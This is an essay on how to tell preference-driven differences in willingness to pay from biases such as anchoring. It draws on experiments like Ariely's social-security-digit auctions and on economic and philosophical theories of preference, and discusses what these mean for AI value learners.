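# When a difference in what people will pay shows a preference, and when it shows a mistake

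## One detail changes and so does the price

Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would give for something. Economists and market researchers use it to estimate demand, set prices and measure in money how much people value a good. The same person may offer more or less for the same kind of chocolate after a small change in the flavour, the seller or the question. Some of these differences follow from her preferences, while others are mistakes that she would disown if someone pointed them out. Economists and philosophers have long tried to tell the two apart. Anyone who builds a value learner also has to do this. A value learner is an AI system that works out what people want from what they do, say or rate, and then acts on it.

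Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want), described three sales of chocolate in *Three anchorings* (2018). In each, changing one detail changes the price. In one sale the detail is a number. An experimenter asks a buyer whether she would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number for some chocolates, then asks what she would actually pay. Her answer shifts towards that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another sale, one seller is ordinarily polite and the other very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the polite one more. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting, and he expects the delicious batch to sell for more.

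Armstrong judges the sales differently although they have the same form. He considers the influence of the digits a bias, a systematic departure of choice from what the person prefers, and writes that nobody argues people really value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. The case of the rude seller is debatable, because rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but one can argue that manners ought to count in dealings between people. The difference in what people will pay for delicious and disgusting chocolate is plainly a preference, and he adds that "taste" is a loose synonym of "preference".

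Only the result for the anchored sale is backed by experiments. Armstrong predicts the other two results without testing them, and he also predicts how people would judge them. The predictions are easy to believe, but they matter to his argument because he relies on people's agreement to sort the cases. He holds that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an imperfect agent wants and how it errs, so a value learner needs some outside assumption. He proposes to take it from the models people have of themselves and each other, and he treats their wide agreement about who is being irrational as a sign that these models are alike. That seems a reasonable place to start, but it helps least with the rude seller, where people disagree.

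### Finding the highest price

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define willingness to pay as the maximum price a consumer would pay for a stated quantity of a product. At that price, she is indifferent between buying and keeping her money. Nobody can observe this price directly, and the usual methods of estimating it have different faults.

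The cheapest way to measure what people will pay is to ask an open question: what is the most you would pay for this? People don't have to pay the price they name, and they tend to answer high. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same goods, and found the hypothetical figures about 21% higher on average. At that rate, buyers who would actually pay £3 say £3.63. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020) write in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* that part of the problem is that people often have no price stored in memory and have to construct one on the spot. Nearby details can influence a price constructed this way.

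A purchase involves real money but only sets a limit on what the shopper would have paid. A shopper who buys a bar at £2 was willing to pay at least £2, and perhaps £5. A shopper who leaves it on the shelf was willing to pay less than £2. Finding the most that shoppers would pay would take many sales at many prices, and Hofstetter and colleagues point out that shop prices often vary too little for that.

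Experimenters therefore often ask for bids under a rule that makes bidding honestly the best strategy. The best-known such rule is usually called BDM, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who published it in 1964. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the drawn price, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, she buys nothing and pays nothing.

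Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth exactly £3 to her, and the price may fall anywhere between zero and £5.

- If she bids £3, she buys whenever the price is £3 or less and never pays more than the bar is worth to her.
- If she bids £4, the exaggeration matters only when the price lands between £3 and £4. At £3.60 she has to buy, and she loses 60p.
- If she bids £2, the understatement matters only when the price lands between £2 and £3. At £2.40 she goes without a bar that would have left her 60p better off.

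No draw leaves her better off for having lied, because her bid settles whether she buys and has no effect on what she pays.

Experimenters often find the rule hard to explain, so Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents it as a list of 2,000 simple choices. The first is between a cheeseburger and one cent, the second is between a cheeseburger and two cents, and so on up to $20. The experimenter will pick one question at random and give a participant whatever she chose there, so a false answer either changes nothing or leaves her with the option she likes less. To save time, she names the amount at which she would switch from the burger to the money. The argument requires only that she avoid gambles that are worse than another whichever question is picked, not that she be good at calculating odds.

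People seem to follow the rule well when someone explains it carefully. Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field*, tried four versions of it with 200 villagers in rural Uganda. One item on sale was a voucher that buyers could immediately exchange for 1,400 Ugandan shillings in cash. The optimal bid was therefore 1,400 shillings, and about 86% of participants made it. The voucher's face value lets anyone check whether a bid is a mistake. Chocolate has no face value, so people can disagree about whether a strange bid for it is a mistake.

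The rule removes the reason to misreport a value, but an honest bid can still be mistaken if irrelevant details influenced that value. Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023), in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, describe a growing number of experiments in which bids shift with the distribution of prices the experimenter might draw, although that distribution gives no reason to bid differently. Burchardi and colleagues suggest that participants may treat the distribution's prominent features as anchors, or as hints about what the good is worth.

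### Same liking, different wealth

A gap between two people's prices may reflect nothing about the good at all. Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024), in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, separate the two ingredients of willingness to pay in a short model. A buyer has a liking *t* for the good and an income *y* at the time of purchase. If she buys at price *p*, her utility is *t* + *u*(*y* − *p*), where *u* is the value to her of the money she has left. If she does not buy, it is *u*(*y*). Her willingness to pay is the price at which the two are equal:

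*t* + *u*(*y* − *p*) = *u*(*y*)

The function *u* is concave, meaning that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. If *u* is the natural logarithm, for example, the equation gives *p* = *y*(1 − e^(−*t*)), so for a fixed liking the highest price a buyer will pay rises in proportion to income. Suppose two buyers have the same liking for a bar of chocolate, *t* = 0.01, but one has £100 to spend and the other has £300. The poorer buyer will pay at most about £1 and the richer about £3. Neither has made a mistake, because each pound matters less to the richer buyer.

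The buyer with £100 could also bid £3 if her liking were about three times as strong. Someone who sees only the bids cannot tell a rich, mildly interested buyer from a poor, keen one. The imagined market planner in Augias and colleagues' paper cannot tell them apart either, and they warn that a low willingness to pay often indicates hardship. A value learner that ranked people's wants by the money they offered would give extra weight to the wants of the rich.

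Comparing one person's answers in two settings largely removes this difficulty, since her wealth stays the same while the detail changes. But she may remember her first answer and adjust the second to fit. Randomly assigning people to groups avoids that problem. Hofstetter and colleagues randomly assigned 826 students at a Swiss university to three groups and measured their willingness to pay for a gym bag with an open question, a yes-or-no offer at a single price, or a binding BDM bid. The groups did not differ significantly in income, age or budget for clothes. The open question produced a significantly higher average than the BDM bids, and since income was balanced across the groups, the method of asking is the likely cause. In the anchored chocolate sale, the last digits of a social security number work much like random assignment, since they have no evident connection with wealth or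 a love of chocolate.

### What a value learner could get wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning what people want. As Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the system observes behaviour and infers a reward function (the formal statement of what an agent wants) that would account for it, rather than starting with one. The original version assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, so it treats none of that behaviour as a mistake.

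Imagine such a system buying chocolate on someone's behalf. Its records show that she offered a polite seller £3 and a rude one £2 for identical bars. If the system treats the gap as a bias, it will buy from the rude seller whenever he is a few pence cheaper. If she does mind buying from a man who insults her, the system has overridden a real preference. Suppose the records also include a £3 bid she made just after thinking of a high number, for a bar she would otherwise value at £2. If the system treats that bid as what the bar is worth to her, it will keep buying the bar at £2.80 and so act on a mistake. A designer cannot prevent both failures by adjusting how readily the system corrects people, because a change that makes one less likely makes the other more likely.

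The more familiar failure in existing products is catering to users' mistakes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that current efforts rely heavily on giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want, even though a person may click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values.

The question is difficult partly because "preference" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) starts with a broad one, a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks one thing above another. People disagree about where to look for that ranking.

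A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices, assuming the chooser made no mistake. In the simplest version, if someone picks X when Y was available, then X is at least as good as Y for her. An example in the encyclopedia shows how easily this inference can go wrong. Erna, a dinner guest, declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. The simple rule implies that she is indifferent between the apple and no fruit, since she would choose each when the other was available. In fact she would like the apple but also cares about not taking the last piece, which the observer's description of her options left out.

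A stated preference is what a person says she prefers. It can cover choices she never gets to make, but she loses nothing if her answer is wrong, as with the open question about price.

An informed preference is what a person would choose if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. This is the obvious standard for the anchored buyer, whose informed bid is the one she would make if the digits did not influence her. But informed preferences are hard to identify. Gabriel notes that a designer would have to correct the preferences people actually show, and cannot learn how to do so from observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones and her circumstances, and letting other people decide which of her preferences should count risks paternalism. Even a well-informed person can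 want to hurt herself or someone else, so full information would not make every preference harmless.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons. This makes preferences evidence of those values rather than the final target. The paper also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A parent may think dark chocolate is the better chocolate but buy milk chocolate because her children will eat it. Her purchase is better evidence of what she wanted from the shop than of her own taste.

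### Taste, quality, bias and noise

Suppose Ruth usually bids £2 for a plain bar of chocolate and £3 for one with hazelnuts. Her brother dislikes nuts and bids more for the plain bar. That difference is taste, a liking for one quality over another on which people may differ. When the plain bar is stale, they both bid less for it. Freshness is a matter of product quality, a difference in the thing itself that almost everyone ranks the same way. Armstrong's delicious and disgusting batches are closer to product quality than to taste. His verdict holds under either label, since paying more for better chocolate is not a mistake.

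On some days Ruth offers £1.90 for the plain bar and on others £2.10, for no reason anyone could give. This is random noise, and it averages out over enough bids. But when an experimenter first has her think about the number 84, she bids £3 for the same bar, and after the number 12 she bids £2. This difference does not average out, because she consistently bids more after high numbers. This pattern is a bias, and the extra pound she offers on a particular day is an error.

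Averaging many bids can separate noise from everything else, and bids from other people help separate taste from product quality, but neither method separates taste from bias. Hazelnuts and the number 84 each reliably raise Ruth's bid from £2 to £3. Armstrong discussed this formal similarity in *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019).

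## A random number moves the bid

Armstrong's anchored sale closely follows an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including wine and Belgian chocolates, at the first meeting of a market research course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They described each product briefly without mentioning prices.

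For each product, the students answered the same two questions as Armstrong's buyer, first about a price made from their social security digits and then about the most they would pay. A random device determined which answer would count, and the BDM rule applied to the second. Ariely and colleagues then sorted the students into fifths by their digits and averaged the bids in each fifth.

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
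|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

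The students with the highest digits bid two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. The bottom row gives the correlation between digits and bids, which would be 0 if they had no straight-line relationship and 1 if bids rose with digits in an exact straight line. Each fifth had only about 11 people, and the average bid does not always rise from one fifth to the next, but the correlation was statistically significant for all six products.

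The students were much surer of how the products ranked than of what each was worth. More than 95% of them priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Yet the fifth of students with the highest random numbers bid $27.91 for the average wine, more than twice what the fifth with the lowest numbers bid for the rare one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student whose digits are 25 would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her range does not determine whether she should buy the average wine at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her, and the prices she names afterwards have to fit her first answer. Her later answers are consistent with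 each other because she remembers that first answer, which could also have been no. An economist who saw only the later answers would conclude that she had settled preferences.

### Putting a price on a noise

A student might be unsure what a keyboard is worth only because she has never used it, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something people could experience in full before pricing it: a high-pitched scream played through headphones. Nobody sells such a noise, so participants had no market price to recall. Each participant stated her willingness to accept, the lowest payment for which she would listen again. A version of the BDM rule then determined whether she heard the noise again and what she earned.

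The first of these experiments had 132 participants, most of them MIT students. After hearing a sample of the noise, one group said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for a payment of 10 cents, a second group answered the same question about 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then priced noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 39.8 and the third group for 43.9. All the groups asked for more when the noise was longer.

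The groups' bids did not converge with practice over the nine rounds. The 50-cent group more often bid too high to win a round, so it heard an average of 2.8 noises and earned $1.53, while the 10-cent group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16.

Ariely and colleagues then made the noises ten times longer and the payments ten times larger, and took the anchor from the first three digits of each participant's social security number. Among the 90 students, those with above-median digits asked for $5.76 on average and the rest for $3.55. Participants' own earlier answers had a similar influence. People who priced a 600-second noise first asked for $5.16, but people who priced it last, after two shorter ones, asked for $7.15. For the 100-second noise, people asked for $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last.

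Competition did not remove the effect either. In another experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other, and the three lowest bidders were each paid the fourth-lowest bid to listen to the noise. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but the gap between groups that had considered 10 cents and those that had considered $1 remained. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. A market can correct one person's odd price by showing her what other people bid, but here everyone in a group had considered the same number.

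### How large the effect now looks

Later researchers mostly found much smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the classroom procedure in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used computer-generated numbers because some people in a pilot had worried about the privacy of their social security numbers. In the version closest to the original, 78 students said how much they would pay for six goods. Those with numbers from 0 to 19 bid $4.82 on average for a pack of milk chocolates, and those with numbers from 80 to 99 bid $4.19. The correlations between number and bid were close to zero for all six goods.

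Two more of their experiments, with 79 students each, measured selling prices instead. The correlations ran from about −0.11 to 0.21 and were significant for only one of the six goods in each experiment. In one experiment, the experimenters left out their explanation of the BDM rule in case it had weakened the anchoring, but the results were similar.

For simple lotteries, they found no anchoring. Among 108 students, the largest correlation between the random number and the selling price of a lottery was 0.08. They suggest this may be because people are used to risky choices or because the lotteries were simple. Chapman and Johnson had earlier found a correlation of 0.45 for a hypothetical lottery with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50. A 50% chance of $100 is much easier to price because the average payout is $50, which was also the median price the students asked. An arbitrary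 number probably has little influence when a buyer can work out a sensible price herself.

Fudenberg and colleagues also list other studies that found weak or no effects. Alevy and colleagues found no effect when they sold peanuts and sports cards in the field, and Tufano found none for an unpleasant drink. Maniadis and Tufano repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They later published this work with List in 2014.

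These results conflict with the original less than they seem to, because all the samples were small. The classroom experiment found a correlation of 0.42 for chocolates among 55 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.62. An observed correlation of zero among 78 people is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.22. A true correlation a little under 0.2 could have produced both results, although each would then be unusual.

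A pooled estimate comes out close to that. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices. They estimated an average correlation of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.34, in a model that lets the true effect differ between studies. It clearly does differ, since they attribute about 88% of the variation in results to real differences between studies and only the rest to chance. The kind of number matters a good deal:

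- For openly random numbers, such as social security digits, the average correlation was 0.21.
- For numbers that the experimenter gave without explanation, it was 0.28.
- For numbers with some bearing on the good, such as a price another person had supposedly paid, it was 0.42.

Suppose buyers' bids for a box of chocolates have a standard deviation of £1, meaning they typically lie about £1 from the average. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 99, a correlation of 0.21 means that buyers who have just considered 84 will bid roughly 50p more on average than buyers who have considered 12. At the 0.42 from the original classroom, the gap would be about £1. At 0.21, the number accounts for only about 4% of the variation in bids. The rest comes from other differences between buyers, including their liking for chocolate and their wealth, and from noise.

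Financial incentives do not reliably remove the effect. The average correlation was 0.16 in studies where every participant made at least one decision with real money behind it, and 0.31 in studies with no incentives. But once Li and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies, they could not distinguish the effect of incentives from zero. The correlation was lower, at 0.14 with an interval that just includes zero, when the number was in a different unit from the price or had no evident connection with it. In one of these studies, people valued a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. The pooled figures may be slightly too high because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature, although a formal test did not confirm this.

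Anchoring is much more reliable for questions of fact. When Klein and colleagues repeated the classic factual tests with 36 samples in 2014, they found stronger effects than the original researchers had. The weakness seems specific to prices, perhaps because a buyer knows how much she likes chocolate but has no similar guide to an obscure statistic.

A recent experiment found anchoring in a method that professionals use to measure what people value. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied a procedure in which an analyst looks for the midpoint of a person's values on some scale. For the size of a flat, the midpoint is the size at which moving up from the smallest flat is worth as much to her as moving up from there to the largest. The analyst proposes a starting point and she corrects it. Among 320 participants,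 the starting point could change the values the procedure produced, and therefore the overall scores of the options being compared. Leaving out the starting point reduced the effect, and so did adding a second one to counter the first. A value learner that offers a person a first guess about her preferences and invites her to correct it could bias her answers in the same way.

### What the number does to the buyer

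Whether an anchored bid is a mistake, and what kind, depends partly on how the number influences it. The oldest explanation comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, whose 1974 paper made anchoring famous. They proposed that people start from the number and adjust towards a better answer but stop too soon. In one of their demonstrations, which Sun and colleagues retell, people had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

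On this view, the buyer could have reached a better bid but stopped adjusting before she got there. Lieder and colleagues accept that people stop early but treat it as a sensible use of limited thought. Each further adjustment takes time and effort, and a slightly more accurate price for a box of chocolates may not be worth the trouble. If they are right, a value learner should correct the bid without concluding that the buyer reasons badly. People should also adjust further when more money is at stake, but the pricing experiments show little sign of this. A large gap remained when Ariely and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold, though even the larger stakes were only a few dollars.

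Another explanation is that the first question changes what comes to mind. A buyer asked whether she would pay $84 for some chocolates looks for reasons they might be worth that much, and she is still thinking about the handmade fillings when she names her own price. If the number had been 12, she would have been more likely to notice how small the box is. Both thoughts may be true and are relevant to the price, but it is a mistake for an arbitrary number to determine which one she considers. Reminding her of the other considerations ought to help, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that the second starting point helped.

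If this were the whole explanation, a high number should make the noise seem worse as well as more expensive. After their high-stakes experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that they had bought spoiled milk. The social security digits that had shifted the prices had no detectable effect on the ranking. In a later experiment, participants chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with a low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who had started with a high one. That difference was not significant, but with only 44 participants the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

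The ranking result fits better with the idea that the number changes how people use the money scale, not how much they like things. There is a precedent in research on the senses, where people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Without a reference tone, the numbers vary greatly from person to person, but the ratios between each person's numbers are fairly stable. If prices work the same way, a value learner could trust the order of someone's bids, and perhaps the ratios, but not the amounts.

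Ariely and colleagues object that dollars are unlike loudness points, because people know what else a dollar will buy. They also found anchoring without money. They asked 59 people at Berkeley whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or listen to the noise for some length of time. People first asked about one minute of noise would accept up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would accept 162 seconds. So anchoring is not limited to money, though people may use any numerical scale, including minutes, just as loosely.

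Even if the random number distorts only the scale, the buyer can lose, because her bid is binding. Suppose she bids $30 after a high number and has to pay $25 for chocolates she would otherwise have valued at $20. She could have spent the $25 on something she ranks higher.

Finally, the buyer may treat the number as information. A price another person paid is evidence of what a good is worth, so a buyer who responds to it may not be making a mistake. That could explain why relevant numbers have about twice the effect of random ones. But some people see information in random numbers too. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which a third of participants thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative. A buyer who thinks this has a false belief, which someone could correct.

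Ariely and colleagues tested the information account by giving people three anchors in a row, each with a different but similarly unpleasant noise. One group considered 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the other considered them in reverse. Someone who treated the amounts as equally good evidence should ask for the same final price in either order. But for the last noise, the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45.3 cents, and the group that had started at 90 asked for 63.1. The first amount affected their final price more than the one they had just seen. This counts against the idea that people weighed the evidence carefully, though they may have taken the first amount as a hint about the going rate and given less attention to the others.

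More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence does not single one out. The best remedy for a value learner depends on which is right. If the buyer stops adjusting too soon, more time to think should help. If she misreads the number, she needs to know that it is random. If the distortion is in the money scale, the learner would do better to ask the buyer which of two things she would rather have.

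### The price that is left

The noise experiment shows that a buyer's true price is hard to determine, even by trying to remove the random number's influence. The group with no anchoring question asked for 43.9 cents, while the average of the 10-cent and 50-cent groups is 49.7 cents. Leaving the number out and averaging over different numbers both seem fair ways to remove its influence, but they give different prices. Even the group with no anchoring question saw numbers, because everyone in the experiment was shown a chart of the prices the computer might draw, from 5 to 100 cents. Bids in other BDM experiments shift with that kind of information.

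Ariely and colleagues doubt that people have a settled price that could be recovered from their bids. They conclude that choices can satisfy economists' tests of consistency without revealing true preferences. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they add that if people don't reliably know what they like, one cannot assume that voluntary trade makes them better off.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) made a related criticism of economists who hope to find people's true preferences by removing the biases from their behaviour. This method assumes that each person contains what they call an "inner rational agent", which has consistent preferences but can't act on them because of psychological errors. They see no good psychological reason to believe in such an agent. If they are right, there may be no definite amount that the anchored buyer would have bid without her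 errors.

This makes it harder to call anchoring a bias, because a biased bid has to depart from what the buyer prefers. If any price from $5 to $30 would suit her equally well, a bid of $25 does not depart from her preferences. But she can still object to how she arrived at it. She would not accept her social security number as a reason to pay $25 instead of $10, and a seller who could choose the anchor could use it to take the extra $15 from her.

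Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply the constructed view to AI. They describe preferences as having layers: passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and lasting values. They argue that people form all of these through interaction and that all of them change over time. Asking someone what she prefers is itself an intervention, so a value learner risks changing preferences when it measures them. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, and their proposed standards include that the person would endorse the changes on reflection and that nobody has manipulated her.

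The warning about measurement seems right, and the experiment by Sun and colleagues supports it. But the proposal leaves the original question open. To avoid manipulating people, a system has to know which influences on a preference count as manipulation, and that is much the same as knowing which differences in price are errors. Kanwal and Tran also describe lasting values as relatively stable, so an unstable price for chocolates doesn't have to mean that everything a person cares about is equally unstable.

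A different reply from defenders of stable preferences is that noise can make a consistent person look inconsistent. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues examine this for lotteries in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026). Researchers have long found that people favour the safer of two options more often when they choose between them than when they put a value on each. Many have concluded that people construct their preferences afresh for each task.

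A simple case shows why that may not follow. Suppose Ruth slightly prefers a sure $14 to a coin flip for $30. When she chooses directly, she takes the $14 on 80% of occasions. When she has to say how much cash the coin flip is worth to her, her answers are more erratic, and only 60% of them are below $14. She favours the safe option more than half the time in both tasks, as someone with a single stable preference would, and the percentages differ only because her answers are noisier in the second task. Across a group of people who also differ in their preferences, the two percentages can differ even more.

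O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of percentages are consistent with stable preferences and compared them with the results of 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. On this evidence, much of what looked like inconsistency could be noise.

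The newer data also allowed a stronger test, because the same people had made choices and given valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues used each person's pair of answers and assumed that preferences and noise both follow bell curves. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choices looked more cautious in about half of the groupings, and valuations did in the other half. The rejections may also be due to wrong bell-curve assumptions. So noise explains a good part of the older evidence, but probably not all of it.

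Noise explains anchoring even less well. Because noise averages out, a stable preference plus noise can't produce a real correlation between random digits and bids. A defender of stable preferences can add that the number biases the bid, but then has to say what the bid would have been without the number.

The better reply to the constructed view is that the effect may be small and that some rankings stay the same when the number changes. Ariely and colleagues drew their conclusion from bids that tripled between the lowest and highest digits. But if a random number accounts for only about 4% of the variation in bids, most people may have a rough price in mind that shifts only slightly with the number. Nearly all the MIT students still ranked the rare wine above the average one, and high digits did not make people rank the noise any worse among life's annoyances. Rough prices and stable rankings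 are less than a settled price for every good, but a value learner can still use them.

A value learner can also know that a buyer's digits should not affect her price without knowing her true price. It can avoid mentioning numbers before it asks for a price, and it can discount a high bid that follows a high number. It is harder to say how large the discount should be, and if the buyer has only a range of acceptable prices, no single price in that range is the right one.

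## Chocolate with nuts: is taste the same as preference?

Suppose Leila will pay up to £3 for a bar of chocolate with hazelnuts and up to £1 for the same bar without them. If someone tells her that the nuts account for the extra £2, she will agree, and she will have no reason to take back her £3 bid, because she likes nuts. An anchored buyer does have a reason to take back her bid once she learns that her digits influenced it.

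Armstrong's *Three anchorings* loosely equates taste with preference, which does no harm in Leila's case. But someone can have a taste for one thing and prefer another. Her friend Tom loves hazelnuts but is allergic to them, so he has a taste for the nut bar and prefers the plain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a preference partial if it compares options in one respect, and total if it takes everything into account. A taste is a partial preference, so Leila's taste determines what she will pay only because the two bars differ in nothing else she cares about.

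### Why the gap deserves respect

The simplest defence of Leila's £3 is that the flavour is part of what she is buying. She eats the nuts, and they change what eating the bar is like, whereas the digits of a social security number aren't part of the bar at all.

It is also hard to say by what standard Leila's liking for hazelnuts could be wrong. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a preference is irrational only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief. If Leila pays extra because she thinks hazelnuts prevent colds, a doctor can correct her, and she may stop paying the extra £2. If she just likes the crunch, there is no belief to correct. Some philosophers reply that preferences are beliefs about what is good, and so can be mistaken. Even if they are right, it isn't clear what Leila has got wrong about hazelnuts.

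She would also make the same choice with full knowledge, because she has eaten both bars many times and already knows the ingredients and the price.

Finally, the principle of consumer sovereignty holds that buyers' own choices should decide what producers make and what counts as good for the buyers. The economist John Harsanyi defended a closely related principle, preference autonomy, which says that the final test of what is good or bad for a person is what she herself wants. De Vita opposes this view in *Individual preferences and social justice* but describes it as still immensely influential in welfare economics. Harsanyi meant informed preferences, so his principle doesn't rule out treating the anchored bid as a mistake.

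Two arguments support consumer sovereignty. The first is that Leila knows better than anyone how hazelnuts taste to her. The second is that the decision belongs to her, even if someone else knows better. Evidence that people misjudge their own tastes weakens the first argument but not the second.

The defence works a little differently for product quality. A value learner with no data on Leila can safely predict that she will pay less for a stale bar, because nearly everyone would, but it can't predict whether she wants nuts. Wide agreement makes a preference easier to predict but no more correct. Anchoring is a bias even though many people are prone to it, and someone with an unusual taste for stale liquorice is not making a mistake.

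Judgments of quality, however, are more prone to factual error than judgments of taste. Buyers often judge freshness from the wrapper or the date before they eat, so Leila may undervalue a fresh bar. Her claim to know best is stronger for taste, because only she can check whether she enjoys hazelnuts, while other people can check whether a bar is fresh.

### The same taste for everyone

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that a gap like Leila's need not reflect a special taste. Their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that an argument should stop once it comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker meant instead that there is no need to argue about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they are stable and much the same for everyone. They concluded that an economist who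 sees two people behave differently should keep looking for differences in the prices and incomes they face.

To make this work, they assumed that households have preferences over "commodities", such as health or the appreciation of music, rather than over market goods. A household wants market goods only because it can combine them with its time and skills to produce these commodities. Its utility is *U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ), where each *Z* is the amount of one commodity. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit.

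For chocolate, the commodity might be enjoyment. Suppose Leila and her colleague Sam both value a unit of enjoyment at £1. Leila gets three units from the nut bar and one from the plain bar, while Sam gets one from either. She will pay £3 for the nut bar and £1 for the plain bar, and he will pay £1 for either, although they want the same thing.

Stigler and Becker used the idea to explain why people who listen to good music come to want more of it. Past listening builds a skill, which they call consumption capital. Suppose a novice needs an hour of listening to get one unit of appreciation, and after some practice she needs only half an hour. Because each unit takes less time, she consumes more units. If she goes from four units a week to ten, her listening rises from four hours to five, but if she goes only to six, it falls to three.

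Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If a dose becomes half as effective and the user cuts his euphoria only from four units to three, he needs six doses instead of four. An observer would say that both people had developed a stronger taste. In the model their tastes are constant, but the cost of satisfying them has changed.

This leaves little room for mistakes. Stigler and Becker note that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm would be worse off if someone stopped him. But their account of advertising allows for mistakes. They suppose that advertising raises the amount of a commodity that a buyer thinks she gets from a product, "correctly or incorrectly". If a unit of enjoyment is worth *π* to her and she expects *g* units from a bar, she will pay up to *πg*. If *π* is £1, an advertisement that raises *g* from one to three raises the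 most she will pay from £1 to £3, just as hazelnuts do, even if its claims are false. So even someone who accepts the whole theory has to distinguish what the buyer gets from what she thinks she gets.

They admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. One of its predictions is that a lasting change in people's surroundings should alter the habits of the young more than those of the old, who have invested more in their existing habits and have fewer years to benefit from new ones.

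It does less to explain Leila. If she gets more from a nut bar because she grew up eating pralines, her past consumption accounts for the difference. But if she gets more from it because of how hazelnuts taste to her, the difference in taste has only moved from one part of the model to another. Stigler and Becker half concede this when they write that they have partly translated unstable tastes into the household's means of production. Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say that her tastes had changed. That objection is about how people use the word "tastes", and economists are free to use it differently.

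The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers better evidence against the theory. Appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones, and children lose interest in their favourite activities as they grow up. It would be odd to say that in every such case only beliefs or costs had changed. So the theory is most useful as a warning that a change in what someone buys need not be a change in what she ultimately wants. It gives a value learner no good reason to expect Leila and Sam to enjoy the same bar.

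### Choosing a snack for next week

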